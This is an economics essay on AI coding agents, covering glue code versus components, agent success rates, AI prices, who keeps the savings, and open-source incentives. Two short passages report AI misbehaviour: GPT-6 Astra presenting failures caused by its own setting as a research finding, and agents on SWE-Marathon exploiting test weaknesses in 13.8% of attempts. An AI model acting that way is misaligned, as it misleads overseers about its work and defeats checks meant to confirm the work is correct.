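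Surveys give higher numbers, partly because they count more activities as coding. In Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, developers reported spending 32% of their week writing or improving code, 19% on maintenance, 12% on testing and 4% on security. CodeCraftGuru's *Developers spend most of their time not coding* reports that the research firm IDC put application development at 16% of developers' time in 2024. Atlassian (2025) gives the same share for coding.

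The relevant figure depends on the tool. Autocomplete mostly saves typing, so 52 minutes is a reasonable guide to the time it can affect. A coding agent also reads code, runs tests and fixes bugs, and Sonar's four categories add up to 67% of the week. Work outside the editor can also take a lot of time. Bhati notes that the average change at Google takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. That is longer than the median developer in Software's data spent writing code in a whole day.

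None of these figures separates structural code from components. An hour in an editor counts the same whether the developer is writing a tax calculator or the script that installs it. The 95% estimate for glue code doesn't provide that split, because it covers lines of code, not hours. The invoicing firm's 100 structural hours are an assumption, and the real number at a similar firm could be several times larger.

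### Why connecting code may be harder for AI

Suppose the invoicing firm changes banks and has to send its payment files in a new format. The bank publishes the format, but the programmer also has to know that the old code subtracts card fees before it writes the file, that the accounting program needs the amount before fees, and that the bank rejects files sent after 5 p.m. The facts about fees are in two parts of the code. Only the engineer who dealt with the last rejected file may know the 5 p.m. rule.

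A tax calculator needs few such facts, because its interface covers nearly everything that goes in and comes out. Structural code often depends on facts that nobody has collected in one place. The earlier test of Claude Code on a single product showed that an agent can't look up facts nobody has written down. Research cited in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) also found that AI tools do worse when classes (units of code that bundle data with the operations on it) depend on one another in complex ways.

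Errors in connections are also harder to catch. Say a program has 20 components and 20 connections, and an agent gets each of them wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. If tests catch 90% of the faulty components, the chance that all 20 components are right is:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^20 = 0.96

If tests catch only half of the faulty connections, the chance that all 20 connections are right is:

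(1 − 0.02 × 0.5)^20 = 0.82

The agent is equally good at both kinds of work, but the connections are more than four times as likely to leave a fault in the product. These rates are invented, but connections are likely to have fewer good tests because the tests are harder to set up. To test the link to the bank, the firm needs a running copy of its service, realistic customer records, and a stand-in for the bank that fails in the same ways as the real one. An agent can write the stand-in, but if it has misread the bank's documentation, the stand-in will accept code based on the same misreading.

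Tests of single parts are much easier to produce in bulk. Bhati describes a Meta tool that wrote tests for Instagram's code. About 75% of the tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% ran code that no earlier test had covered. Meta could automatically discard tests that failed any of these conditions, because a computer can check all three in moments. The invoicing firm has no comparably quick way to check whether its stand-in behaves like the bank.

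Some evidence from whole organizations fits this account. Bhati cites a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research program. The survey found that organizations using more AI delivered changes faster but less stably. It can't show that AI caused the instability, or that the faults were in the connections between components.

### Why it may be easier

On the other hand, a lot of glue code is dull and takes more patience than invention. It renames a field, divides by 100 or retries a request when a server doesn't respond. Banks, tax offices and payment companies publish their formats, often with examples, and an agent can read a long specification in minutes.

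Many connection errors are also obvious as soon as the parts run together. If the invoicing service sends a date in the wrong format, the bank's system will probably reject it with a message the agent can act on. Errors that produce no message do more damage, such as a price in cents that another program treats as dollars. Programmers can make many of these errors obvious too. In many languages, they can define cents and dollars as different types of data, and the compiler will then reject code that mixes them. Changing an old program in this way used to be tedious, but an agent can do most of the editing.

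The firm can also write down what the agent doesn't know. Supplying the missing information worked well in the Claude Code test. Somebody at the invoicing firm has to remember the 5 p.m. rule once and put it in a file, and then every agent that works on the bank connection can read it.

Deployment may be improving for a similar reason. If a firm keeps its server setup as code, an agent can start a complete test copy of the service, run last year's orders through it and compare the bills with the originals. Agents have a harder time helping with settings that exist only on another company's web pages, and those settings took up most of Karpathy's week on MenuGen.

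So agents should do well on documented connections that fail visibly, and badly on undocumented ones that fail silently. A firm can document some of its connections and make their failures visible, so the split between components and structural code matters less than it appears.

### Success rates at OpenAI

Most coding benchmarks start with a clear task and end with a set of tests, so they contain little of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is closer to everyday practice because it estimates how often the company's own coding agents finished their work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of the work of monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the work of writing code for model inference and serving.

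Serving code takes in users' requests, passes them to the computers that run the model and sends back the answers. Much of it is structural code, but it also has to be extremely fast, which would make it difficult to write even if nothing needed connecting. Monitoring is also structural work, but an agent can do it without changing the system much. The results suggest that agents are much better at monitoring a complicated system than at rewriting it, so they don't show that structural work as a whole is hard for agents.

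*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says in its headline that the agents "stumble on core software engineering". That description is too broad, because very few companies write their own code for serving models. The invoicing firm would rent a model and write a few hundred lines of code to call it.

The difference between a 25% and a 79% success rate can still decide whether an agent saves money. Suppose an engineer could do a job in three hours for $300. If each agent attempt costs $50 and takes an engineer an hour to check, the firm pays $150 per attempt. If attempts are independent, a finished job costs an average of about $190 at a 79% success rate ($150/0.79) and $600 at 25%. At the lower rate, it would be cheaper for the firm to do the work by hand unless it could find a cheaper way to check the results.

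Agents are improving at longer tasks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI estimates agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed what they give agents.

Public projects give some idea of how much coordination such code needs. Li and colleagues studied vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models. In 2023, vLLM had 38 merged pull requests a month, with an average of 0.87 general comments on each. From January 2025 to June 2026, it had 797 a month, with an average of 3.63 comments on each. That is a rise from about 33 comments a month to about 2,900, although the typical change stayed small, adding 19 lines across two files in the later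 period.

Both projects became far more popular in those years, and an average of 274 people a month contributed to vLLM in the later period. Li and colleagues had no comparison group, and they attribute 15% to 20% of the increase in comments to bots. The discussion may have grown mainly because more people took part, but the comments still suggest that contributors don't agree on code more easily when it takes less work to write.

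### Whole jobs

In other tests, AI attempts an entire job, though usually not a software job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a human employee. In October, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but none of the six models tested that month met the full standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

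The zero is partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes AI look further from doing the job than it is.

The test includes very little structural code, and models did better on defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. But one failure was a configuration error of the kind that makes structural code expensive. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Hong and colleagues write that GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. The program ran, and every part may have been correct, but one setting didn't suit the parts it connected.

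The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the 2025 rate.

The index covers 240 projects in 23 fields, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, so software can only be part of it. The same reader writes that 35.7% of the early failures were incomplete or malformed deliverables. Agents have clearly become much better at putting all the pieces of a project together in a usable form, which is related to integration. But a freelancer usually hands over a finished product and leaves, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can fit new code into a ten-year-old billing system, or keep it working when the bank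 changes its rules.

### Agents that work together, and agents that work for a long time

CooperBench comes closer to testing integration in isolation. Single agents and pairs of agents did the same work, and the pairs performed about 30% worse, so the gap measures the effect of dividing a job and combining the halves.

A firm could respond by organizing its agents better. Bhati suggests explicit rules about which agent owns which part, structured messages, a shared record of the state of the work, and a coordinator that decides which evidence to trust. Somebody has to build and maintain all of that, so a team of agents needs its own structural code, which customers never use.

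SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks, avoids the division but requires one system to keep a large piece of work consistent. In Bhati's summary of the initial results, attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average, and no combination of model and settings succeeded on the first attempt more than 30% of the time. At a 30% success rate, each success would take about 91 million tokens on average. Long tasks require many parts to fit together, but agents can also fail them for other reasons, such as losing track of the original request.

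In 13.8% of attempts, the agents also exploited a weakness in the test instead of solving the problem as intended. This is a serious problem for connecting code in particular, because a test of the whole system is often the only evidence that the connections work. At that rate, an engineer has to examine how the agent passed. The results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

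### Will there be more structural code or less?

AI could also change how much structural code a program needs. A library saves programmers from writing common functions, but it adds some structural code, such as glue code to fit its formats, and its updates can break other parts of the program. If an agent can write a function in minutes, a firm may prefer its own version with only the features it needs.

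Whether that saves money depends mostly on upkeep. In this invented example, the firm needs a function for ten years:

| Choice | Initial hours | Hours of upkeep a year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Own version, written by hand | 40 | 3 | 70 |
| Own version, written by an agent | 4 | 3 | 34 |
| Simple own version, written by an agent | 4 | 1 | 14 |

The agent halves the cost of the firm's own version, but the library is still cheaper unless the function is simple enough to need little attention. For a complicated job such as encryption, the firm also has to find security flaws, as part of the upkeep, that volunteers or a supplier would otherwise have found.

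When firms replace a shared library with their own versions, the effect on everyone's costs could be worse than the effect on one firm's. If a thousand firms share the library, its maintainers fix a flaw once and each firm installs the update. If each firm has its own version, a thousand engineers or agents have to look for similar flaws separately, and some won't. But a flaw in one firm's version doesn't expose the other 999.

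The evidence that agents are moving programmers away from libraries is indirect. Mao and colleagues think AI writes each piece of code from scratch. In the paper on agents across the software lifecycle, Bhati argues that agents lean toward more code because producing it takes little effort, and toward local fixes because redesigning a whole system uses many tokens. Bhati gives no data for either tendency. Popular libraries appear many times in models' training data, which could instead make models use those libraries more.

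A preference for local fixes would add structural code over time. If the bank connection fails for one country, the cheapest repair is a special case for that country. After twenty such repairs, every later change to the connection has to work with twenty special cases. Redesigning the connection might cost more this week but much less over ten years, yet an agent with a task and a token budget has little reason to suggest that unless someone asks.

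The opposite could happen if one agent builds the whole program. Companies often divide software along team lines so that people can work without constantly consulting one another. Each division needs an interface, and the teams need documents and meetings to agree on it. An agent that writes both sides doesn't need the division to avoid consultation. Replacing ten parts with five larger ones reduces the possible pairs of parts from 45 to 10. The CooperBench result also suggests that a single agent does better with undivided work.

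But interfaces also limit how much damage a change can do, and they let an engineer review or replace one part without understanding the rest. If the invoicing firm's tax calculator and payment code became a single block, a change to the Spanish tax rate could in principle break payments in Canada. The firm would spend less on glue code but more on checking changes. It would still have to connect to the bank, the shops' order systems and the tax offices, which other organizations run.

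### What is left of the invoicing budget

Free components would cut the invoicing firm's lifetime cost by 30%. If agents also wrote all the structural code at no cost, the saving would be 40%, leaving a cost of $60,000. To show how much depends on the assumed 100 structural hours, the table varies the split between components and structural code while keeping the total at 400 coding hours.

| Structural hours | Component hours | Saving if agents write only components | Saving if agents write both |
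|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 30% | 40% |
| 200 | 200 | 20% | 40% |
| 380 | 20 | 2% | 40% |

The last row applies the 95% estimate to hours, though the estimate's source does not. If agents could write components but not the code between them, savings would depend heavily on how the hours are divided, and a firm like the one in the last row would save almost nothing. If agents could write both, the division wouldn't affect savings. The evidence from OpenAI and the benchmarks puts agents somewhere between these two cases. If they did all the component work and half the structural work, the firm would save 35% with 100 structural hours and 21% with 380.

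Even in the best case, 600 hours of design, checking and upkeep remain. Some of those hours go to structural code too, such as when an engineer updates the bank connection for a new file format or checks that prices arrive in the right unit. If the connections later need a lot of attention, writing them takes the smallest share of the hours spent on them.

The quality of the agents' structural code therefore matters more to the firm than the hours saved on writing it. If maintenance and operation took a third longer, the extra 100 hours would cancel the whole saving from automating structural code. Well-documented connections that fail visibly could save another 100 hours if they cut the remaining 600 hours by a sixth.

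## Who keeps the savings from cheaper code?

Cost is what the firm spends to make and run the invoicing service, price is what the shops that use it pay, and value is each supplier's share of that money. If agents wrote the code for free, the cost would fall, but the shops might still pay the same price. AI can also move value from one supplier to another without changing the cost or the price.

In this invented example, 1,000 shops each pay $150 over the life of the service. The firm takes in $150,000 and spends $100,000, making a profit of $50,000. Agents then write all the components, which saves $30,000 in engineers' time, but the AI supplier charges $10,000. The lifetime cost falls to $80,000, a saving of 20% instead of the 30% it would have been without the AI bill. Who gets that $20,000 depends on how much competition there is.

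| Situation | Shops pay | AI supplier receives | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $150,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Rival software firms save as much and compete on price | $130,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| The firm has no close rivals | $150,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| The AI supplier has no close rivals | $150,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

In the last case, the AI supplier charges as much as the engineers used to, so software gets no cheaper for the firm or the shops. This case is extreme because firms can usually switch models, but a milder version is possible whenever one model is clearly better than the rest. In all three cases with AI, the firm's other costs come to $70,000 and the engineers lose $30,000 of work. They may find other work, and Chen and Stratton found no clear fall in employment at the 718 firms they studied.

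### Cheaper AI and bigger AI bills

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

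None of the five benchmarks tests coding, but the price of coding ability has also fallen. On the Aider coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, which is slower than Roodman and Bye's figure.

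Prices fall fastest just after a new level of ability appears, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If so, AI companies keep more of the savings at first, and their customers get more later.

Most buyers, however, don't look for the cheapest model that can match last year's score. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for the whole range of commercial text and code models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The entire drop came from better models, since the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. A firm that kept buying typical models therefore paid slightly more per token for a more capable model.

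The heaviest users are running up very large bills. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the top users at up to $23,000 a day. At $100 an hour, $2,400 would buy three eight-hour days of an engineer's time, so the agents would have to do the work of three extra people to pay for themselves. Presumably, though, OpenAI pays much less than list price to run its own models, and its researchers' time is worth more than $100 an hour.

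Gartner (2026), which sells technology research and advice, forecast in June that AI coding costs would pass the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects developers to use far more tokens, and suppliers to charge by use instead of a fixed fee per person. Gartner doesn't give a calculation, but roughly, to match a salary of $120,000 a year, AI would have to cost $10,000 a month per developer. That is about twelve times the $856 per developer that the company in He and colleagues' paper spent on Claude Code in April 2026. The company's bill had risen twentyfold in the previous nine months, so a further twelvefold rise by 2028 seems plausible.

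Bills can rise while prices fall because:

AI bill = price of a given ability × amount used

If the price falls to a thirteenth and a firm uses forty times as much, its bill triples. If prices had fallen by 47% a quarter at He and colleagues' company, the same ability would have cost about a seventh as much after nine months. The company's bill rose twentyfold, so its use would have grown about 140-fold, largely because many developers had only just started using the tool.

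Firms also give agents harder work as the models improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a hypothetical AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 two years later. By then the firm may be spending $50,000 on a job that no model could do before.

The invoicing firm would benefit most from falling prices on tasks that don't get harder each year, such as reading an order in an email. If it tests a cheaper model and switches to it, a thirteenfold fall in price would cut the bill for a million emails from $20,000 to about $1,500. If it had built its components a year later with a model of the same ability, the $10,000 bill would have been about $770, and the firm would have saved 29% instead of 20%.

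A large AI bill is fine if it buys enough output. But if a developer's AI costs as much as the developer, output has to double to keep the cost of each piece of work the same. With the 46% gain in pull requests at He and colleagues' company, each pull request would cost 37% more than without AI. Companies might not notice the increase, because most can't yet measure what their AI spending achieves, according to Gartner. It advises giving simple tasks to small, cheap models and saving the best ones for difficult work.

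It is also uncertain how much cheaper finished work has become. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, mainly because the data on how many tokens each model needs came from a single summer. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article expects that price to fall much more slowly than thirteenfold a year, because it includes the cost of failed attempts and the pay of the person who checks the result.

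### How much the AI companies keep

AI suppliers have high revenue per employee. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put it at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI in May 2026, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of large public companies.

That isn't profit, though. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It presumably spent some of that on training new models. Servers make up about 60% of the lifetime cost of a very large AI data center, so a good part of what the invoicing firm pays its AI supplier probably ends up with the companies that make chips and other hardware.

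Investors may also be funding some of the software firms' savings. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, points out that AI companies have been able to sell at a loss because investors cover the difference. The savings could shrink once those investors want a return. Gartner similarly expects model prices to rise as AI companies try to recover what they have spent on infrastructure.

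Gartner (2026) reported in May that the companies that make AI models were moving into the market for coding agents. These companies now compete with firms that build agents on their models, and can keep the margin those firms used to earn.

### Prices, revenue and profit

The best evidence on who has gained would be a comparison of contract prices, subscriptions and profit margins for the same software before and after AI. Revenue is a poorer guide because it falls both when prices fall and when customers leave.

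*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares the latest quarterly results of the freelance marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork with those of a year earlier. Fiverr lost 21.9% of its active buyers and 15.5% of its marketplace revenue, while spending per buyer rose. Its managers partly blamed AI for the decline, citing work that is easy to automate. A general fall in freelancers' rates would normally reduce spending per buyer, but the average could still rise if the buyers with the smallest jobs left first.

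The value of work sold through Upwork fell by 3.6%, but a common measure of the company's operating profit rose by 12.3%. We can't infer much about software from either result, because both sites sell many other services. Both companies' shares have also fallen, but much of the decline began before coding agents arrived.

### What official statistics can miss

Some of the methods behind official statistics can't show whether software has become cheaper to make. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) values the software that firms write for themselves by what they pay their developers. Suppose a firm pays its programmers $600,000 a year, and AI lets them build 60 functions instead of 30. The BEA's figure is $600,000 either way. If the firm instead dismisses half its programmers and still builds 30 functions, the figure falls to $300,000, which wrongly implies that the firm made half as much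 software.

Statisticians normally divide spending by a price index to find out how much people bought. That doesn't help if the price index follows programmers' pay:

measured output = (hourly pay × hours worked) / hourly pay = hours worked

Such a method counts hours worked, regardless of how much programmers get done. It would also do this for custom software from outside contractors if statisticians adjusted it by contractors' pay. To capture the productivity gain, statisticians would have to measure what programmers produced or assume some rate of improvement.

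Consumer software has a different problem. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the price of the same product from month to month without adjusting for quality. If a program's subscription stays at $10 a month while its maker doubles the number of useful functions, the Bureau records no price change, even though each function now costs half as much.

This method can miss much of the fall in AI model prices. Zhu found that prices fell only about 7% a year when tracking each model's own price from month to month, compared with the 40% after adjusting for quality. AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one at a similar price, and comparing each model only with itself doesn't count the improvement. Official price indexes had the same problem with computer chips.

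To adjust for quality, Zhu combined the scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, estimated how prices vary with ability, and calculated how the price of a fixed level of ability had changed. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated fall in price by more than half under some methods. Depending on the method and benchmarks, the estimated fall ranged from 29% to 59% a year. A similar index for ordinary software would need scores for reliability, security and ease of change, which are harder to test than a model's answers.

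### Building instead of buying

Customers can also keep the savings by writing their own software. Malo and colleagues list what a customer should compare:

- Buying costs the subscription, plus connecting the product to other systems, administering it, and being locked in to one seller.
- Building costs the first version, plus checking it, moving the data over, hosting, maintenance, and the expected cost of failures.

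In an invented example, a company with 200 employees pays $10 a month per employee for a screen recorder. Over three years that is $72,000, and connecting and administering it adds $3,000. Building its own recorder would cost the company $5,000 to write, $8,000 to check, $2,000 to switch over and $12,000 a year to host and maintain. If there is a 5% chance of a failure that costs $100,000, the expected cost of failures is $5,000. Over the three years, building would cost $56,000 and buying would cost $75,000.

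A company with only 100 employees would pay $39,000 to buy the software and still $56,000 to build it. Buying would be cheaper even if an agent wrote the first version for free. Writing the code is less than a tenth of the cost of building here, so cheaper checking and maintenance would make much more difference.

The larger company might benefit without building anything. If the seller knows what it would cost the company to build the software itself, it could keep the customer by cutting its price by a little over a quarter. The company would save almost as much as it would by building, but the saving wouldn't appear in any count of home-made software. Malo and colleagues also think sellers may face pressure on prices before they lose sales.

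Surveys suggest that some companies are already choosing to build software rather than buy it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of the respondents, 32% reported that their organization had passed up at least one purchase, of a whole program or a single feature, because its own staff could make the equivalent with coding agents. But a company that skipped one $50 add-on counts the same as one that cancelled a million-dollar contract. The survey also didn't check whether the companies built the tools or whether the tools worked.

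In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, 13,338 people said they build software in-house. Most write small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%), and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Much of what companies build with AI may therefore be software they would never have bought, which benefits them without taking money from software sellers.

National spending hasn't shifted toward building so far:

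| Share of US business spending on software | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom software from contractors | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software that firms write for themselves | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The contractors' share is what remains after subtracting the two shares that Malo and colleagues report. The figures end in the year that agents started to spread, and the last row reflects developers' pay, not how much they build. These limits do less to explain the rise in packaged software's share. If many companies had been cancelling subscriptions, that share would probably have fallen, unless sellers had raised prices for the customers who stayed.

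Installs through Homebrew, a tool used mostly by programmers to install software on Macs, show a similar pattern. Yearly installs of Postman, a commercial program for testing the interfaces between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Bruno, a free alternative, rose from almost none to 75,820, more than half of Postman's total, but its development began before ChatGPT's release. AppFlowy, a free alternative to the note-taking program Notion, had only 2.4% as many installs as Notion.

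There are more alternatives to commercial software to choose from. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source substitutes for twelve commercial products and found 575 possible ones, a third of them created after February 2025. Some may not be real substitutes, because the researchers matched them partly by keyword. The biggest gap is that they didn't follow any individual customer from building a tool to cancelling a subscription. They suggest checking by 2028 whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing vendors has risen above 18.6%.

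A customer who cancels a subscription may not keep all the money, either. The company with its own screen recorder still has to pay for hosting, maintenance and AI. Someone who replaces a writing program with a general chatbot has moved part of the spending to an AI supplier.

### Who pays for free code

Building software is cheap partly because agents can use open-source libraries that other people wrote and maintain for free. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that agents could weaken people's reasons for sharing that code. "Vibe coding" here means letting an agent choose and combine libraries, often without the user knowing which ones.

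Developers who give code away often earn money from it indirectly. People who read the documentation may buy a paid version, hire the developer as a consultant or offer them a job. An AI agent can use the code without sending anyone to the developer's website, so the developer may lose this income.

Koren and colleagues modeled this mathematically. Developers pay to create a library before they know how good it will be. They share it if the expected reward from its users covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Each user picks a library and uses it either directly or through an agent. Good libraries also make the next library cheaper to write, so losing shared code raises costs for everyone who would have built on it.

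AI has two opposing effects in the model. If agents handle a share v of all use:

development cost is multiplied by (1 − v)^(β/θ)

reward per user is multiplied by 1 − v

Koren and colleagues set the weight of existing software in making new software (β) at 1/3, and the ease of switching between using a library directly and using it through an agent (θ) at 3. With these values, if agents handle 70% of use, development gets about 12% cheaper, but developers' reward per user falls by 70%.

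At first, agents only lower costs, because developers adopt them while other users still visit library authors' websites. With the paper's values, developers start about 16% more projects in this period. In the long run, other users turn to agents too. The number of shared libraries then falls by 70%, and their total benefit to users falls by about 36%, even though agents make each library easier to use.

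Developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward fell by no more than about 11%. People who use a library through an agent would have to bring its author at least 84% as much income as direct users do. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay authors according to how often agents use their code, much as Spotify pays musicians. This would return some of the savings to the people whose free work helped make them possible.

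Tailwind, a popular library for styling web pages, fits the model's prediction. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80%, even though more people than ever were using Tailwind. But this is one business, and AI may not explain the whole loss.

The paper's title goes further than its model, in which open source shrinks severely but disappears only as agents take over nearly all use. The result also depends on the assumption that open-source authors earn money only from direct users, though many have other income. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' time, and an engineer whose employer pays for that work doesn't need income from website visitors. The model also uses a value from a study of video games for how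 easily one library can replace another.

Agents could also make shared code less necessary by writing replacements. In the earlier library example, a version written by an agent took the firm 34 hours over ten years, compared with 25 for the shared library. If the invoicing firm had to replace ten such libraries, it would spend an extra 90 hours, or $9,000. That is almost half of the $20,000 it saved on components after paying for AI, but the firm could still develop software. Replacing a complicated library, such as one for encryption, would cost much more.

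### Why budgets can rise when software gets cheaper

Companies can spend more on software every year even if it is getting cheaper, because total spending is price multiplied by quantity. If unit cost halves, prices fall with it, and companies buy three times as much, spending rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

| Quantity after unit cost halves | Change in total spending |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | −25% |
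| Twice as much | None |
| 3 times as much | +50% |

Economists call demand elastic when a fall in price raises the quantity by enough to increase total spending. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, spending changes by this factor:

(new price / old price)^(1 − ε)

Spending rises after a price cut when ε is above 1, and in the last row of the table it is about 1.6. Demand for AI seems to behave this way at many companies, since use has grown faster than the price of a given ability has fallen. But better models and new users have also raised demand.

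Buyers can gain a great deal from cheaper software even if they spend more on it. Suppose a company buys ten software functions at $10,000 each, and the price then falls to $5,000. It saves $50,000 on those ten and buys twenty more. It didn't buy those twenty at the old price, so each must be worth between $5,000 and $10,000 to it. If they are worth $7,500 on average, the company gains $2,500 on each, or another $50,000 in total. It now spends $150,000 on software instead of $100,000, but it is $100,000 better off.

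If the seller's costs had halved but its price had stayed at $10,000 per function, the company would still have spent $100,000 on ten functions, and the seller would have kept the whole saving.

Rising budgets don't prove that software has become cheaper, either. The company might be spending more on AI, repairs to bad code, or features that nobody uses. To find out, it would have to calculate its cost per function, counting only the functions people use.
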